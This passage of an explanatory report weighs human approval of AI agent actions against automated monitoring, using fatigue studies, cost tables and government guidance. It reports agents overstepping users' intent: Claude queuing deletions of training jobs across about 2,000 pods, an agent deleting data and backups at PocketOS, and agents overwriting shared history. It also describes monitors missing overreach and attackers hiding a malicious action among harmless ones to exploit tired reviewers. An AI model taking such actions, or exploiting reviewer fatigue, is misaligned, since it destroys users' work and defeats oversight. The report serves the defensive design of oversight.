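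The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, the result is better evidence of fatigue than the 97% figure, because every tester saw a request they should have refused.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People may overstate their own care, so these answers don't contradict Anthropic's experiment.

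Reviewers also miss mistakes because requests contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents working with files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative requests to 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information a reviewer needs may lie outside the action. If an agent copies a customer list into a folder and later makes the folder public, someone who sees only the second request may not know what it exposes.

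The table shows what asking is worth in the shop example with different reviewers. The middle column uses the average from Anthropic's experiment, and the last uses the figure after 50 requests.

| Share of mistakes noticed in time | Reviewer catches 70% | Reviewer catches 13.6% | Reviewer catches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because nobody can undo the action | $35.00 | $6.80 | $2.50 |
| 90% | $3.63 | $0.70 | $0.26 |
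| 99% | $0.49 | $0.09 | $0.03 |

At 13 cents per request, asking is still worth the cost in every case except when staff notice 99% of mistakes and the reviewer is inattentive. Fatigue is therefore a good reason to stop asking about actions that staff can reliably undo, but not about irreversible ones.

Each unnecessary request may also make the reviewer less careful with the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 50 requests and then gets worse with each one. When the agent asked about every action, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. When it asked about 72% of actions, 22% of the dangerous ones got through, even though some of them went ahead without review. Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it, so operators can't use the simulation to work out how many requests are too many.

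An attacker could exploit the same weakness. In another of Turan's simulations, a cautious system asked a reviewer to approve most routine actions, and the attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. The tired reviewer approved the malicious action 40% of the time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

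### The case for monitoring instead

Anthropic opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that they would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often, but the evidence on fatigue supports its argument. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends software that monitors an agent, flags unusual behaviour, and stops the agent or calls a person. The organisation, a non-profit that works with companies and researchers, warns that such monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that badly calibrated alerts can also overwhelm people.

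In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. The check is a second AI model that examines an action before it takes effect, so it can prevent irreversible mistakes too. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports worse results for an earlier version. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change might not mean that it can overwrite the project's shared history.

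An automated check may also refer a decision to a person who gets it wrong. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the actions first and referred all seven unrequested ones to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time.

Asking for approval at better moments could help. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently don't approve them by reflex. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested a system that chose when people should check an agent's work during a task. In a study with 48 participants, tasks took 13.5% less time than when people checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the earlier checks. The system chose those points to save time, so an operator worried about irreversible actions would need to add checks before those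 actions.

### Small errors, repeated faults and lost versions

Many small reversible errors can add up to a large cost. Suppose a large retailer's agents delete 10,000 files a day, an average of 100 of them by mistake. Costs are the same as in the shop example, and staff notice 99% of mistakes in time. On an average day, staff restore 99 files for $1,980, and the retailer permanently loses one, which costs $5,000. At 20 minutes per file, the restorations would occupy four full-time employees.

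This alone doesn't make approval worthwhile. At $1 per request, approvals would cost $10,000 a day and prevent about $4,900 of losses. The retailer would do better to make the agents more accurate or speed up repairs, options it might miss if it looked at only one deletion at a time.

Repeated faults are more dangerous. Suppose the agents work perfectly on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day a badly written search pattern makes all 10,000 deletions wrong. The average is still 100 mistakes a day, but the staff now have 10,000 files to restore within seven days. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 3,300 hours. Fifty employees working a 40-hour week could restore 6,000 files, and the retailer would lose the other 4,000 unless it could restore them in bulk.

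Anthropic came close to such an accident when Claude, during a long session, tried to stop processes on about 2,000 pods (small groups of programs that run together) and queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran. Restarting one process may be easy, but stopping thousands at once could have destroyed a lot of unfinished work.

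An agent can also use up the undo window before anyone looks. If a program keeps the last 10 versions of a document and the agent saves 11 faulty ones in a minute, the good version is gone. An agent left to work over a two-week holiday could outlast a seven-day window without doing anything unusual.

### Limits, separate backups and rehearsals

Limiting the number or value of actions reduces the damage from a repeated fault. The retailer could stop the agents whenever 500 deletions are awaiting a check. Even if all 500 were wrong, five employees could restore the files within a week, working about 170 hours in total. The limit should cover all the agents together. It should also count only unchecked deletions, because a daily limit of 500 would let a fault affect 3,500 files in a week.

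Limits slow down legitimate work. An agent may also try to get around them by combining many changes into one call, so the system that carries out the deletions should count the affected files, not the agent's requests.

Keeping backups under separate credentials protects against an agent deleting both the data and the backups, as happened to PocketOS. It doesn't help if the agent corrupts the data and the backup program copies the corrupted version, so the operator also needs to keep some backups for longer than it usually takes to notice a mistake.

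Operators should also test that they can restore the data. The rule assumes that undoing always works, and operators who have never tried a restoration don't know how often it fails. Suppose staff notice 99% of mistakes in time but one restoration in ten fails. The shop then recovers from only 89.1% of mistakes, and the value of asking rises from $0.49 to $3.94.

Waghmare and Sufi likewise argue that having an undo command doesn't justify autonomy until the operator has checked, among other things, that it works.

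### What current guidance recommends

Partnership on AI says the need for monitoring depends on three factors: the stakes, how easily someone can reverse the action, and what the agent's design allows it to do, such as remembering past sessions or choosing its own tools. Its examples of irreversible actions include payments, deletions and messages. Calling these irreversible is cautious but broad, since people can undo some payments and deletions for days afterward.

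Government guidance puts more emphasis on human approval. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint advice (CISA, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agencies call for a person to approve actions "where the cost of error is high", such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. That standard depends on severity, so it could cover even a reversible action. The agencies also advise organisations to put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

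After the gym incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals stricter advice. It told them to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and to review and approve what the agents do. Following this advice closely would make an agent less useful, but many people have no backups or monitoring if something goes wrong.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority treats reversibility as one of several factors that determine an agent's risk. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), it recommends human approval at important points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale.

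Developers give agents more freedom when there is a way to recover from their actions. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files within a project without a check, because people can review those edits through version control. The mode checks most other actions that could change something, and its rules block the agent from causing irreversible destruction or sending internal data to outsiders. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic agrees with the government agencies about the riskiest actions, but it relies on software for many decisions that the Australian advice would leave to a person.

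Approval works only if reviewers pay attention. IMDA recommends monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take to respond. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving reviewers between tasks to prevent fatigue, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the agent's work is approved. A low refusal rate could mean that the agent is accurate or that reviewers aren't reading the requests. An operator can find out which by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request that a careful reviewer would refuse, as Anthropic did with its testers. The share of fake requests that reviewers catch is an estimate of *r* for that workplace.
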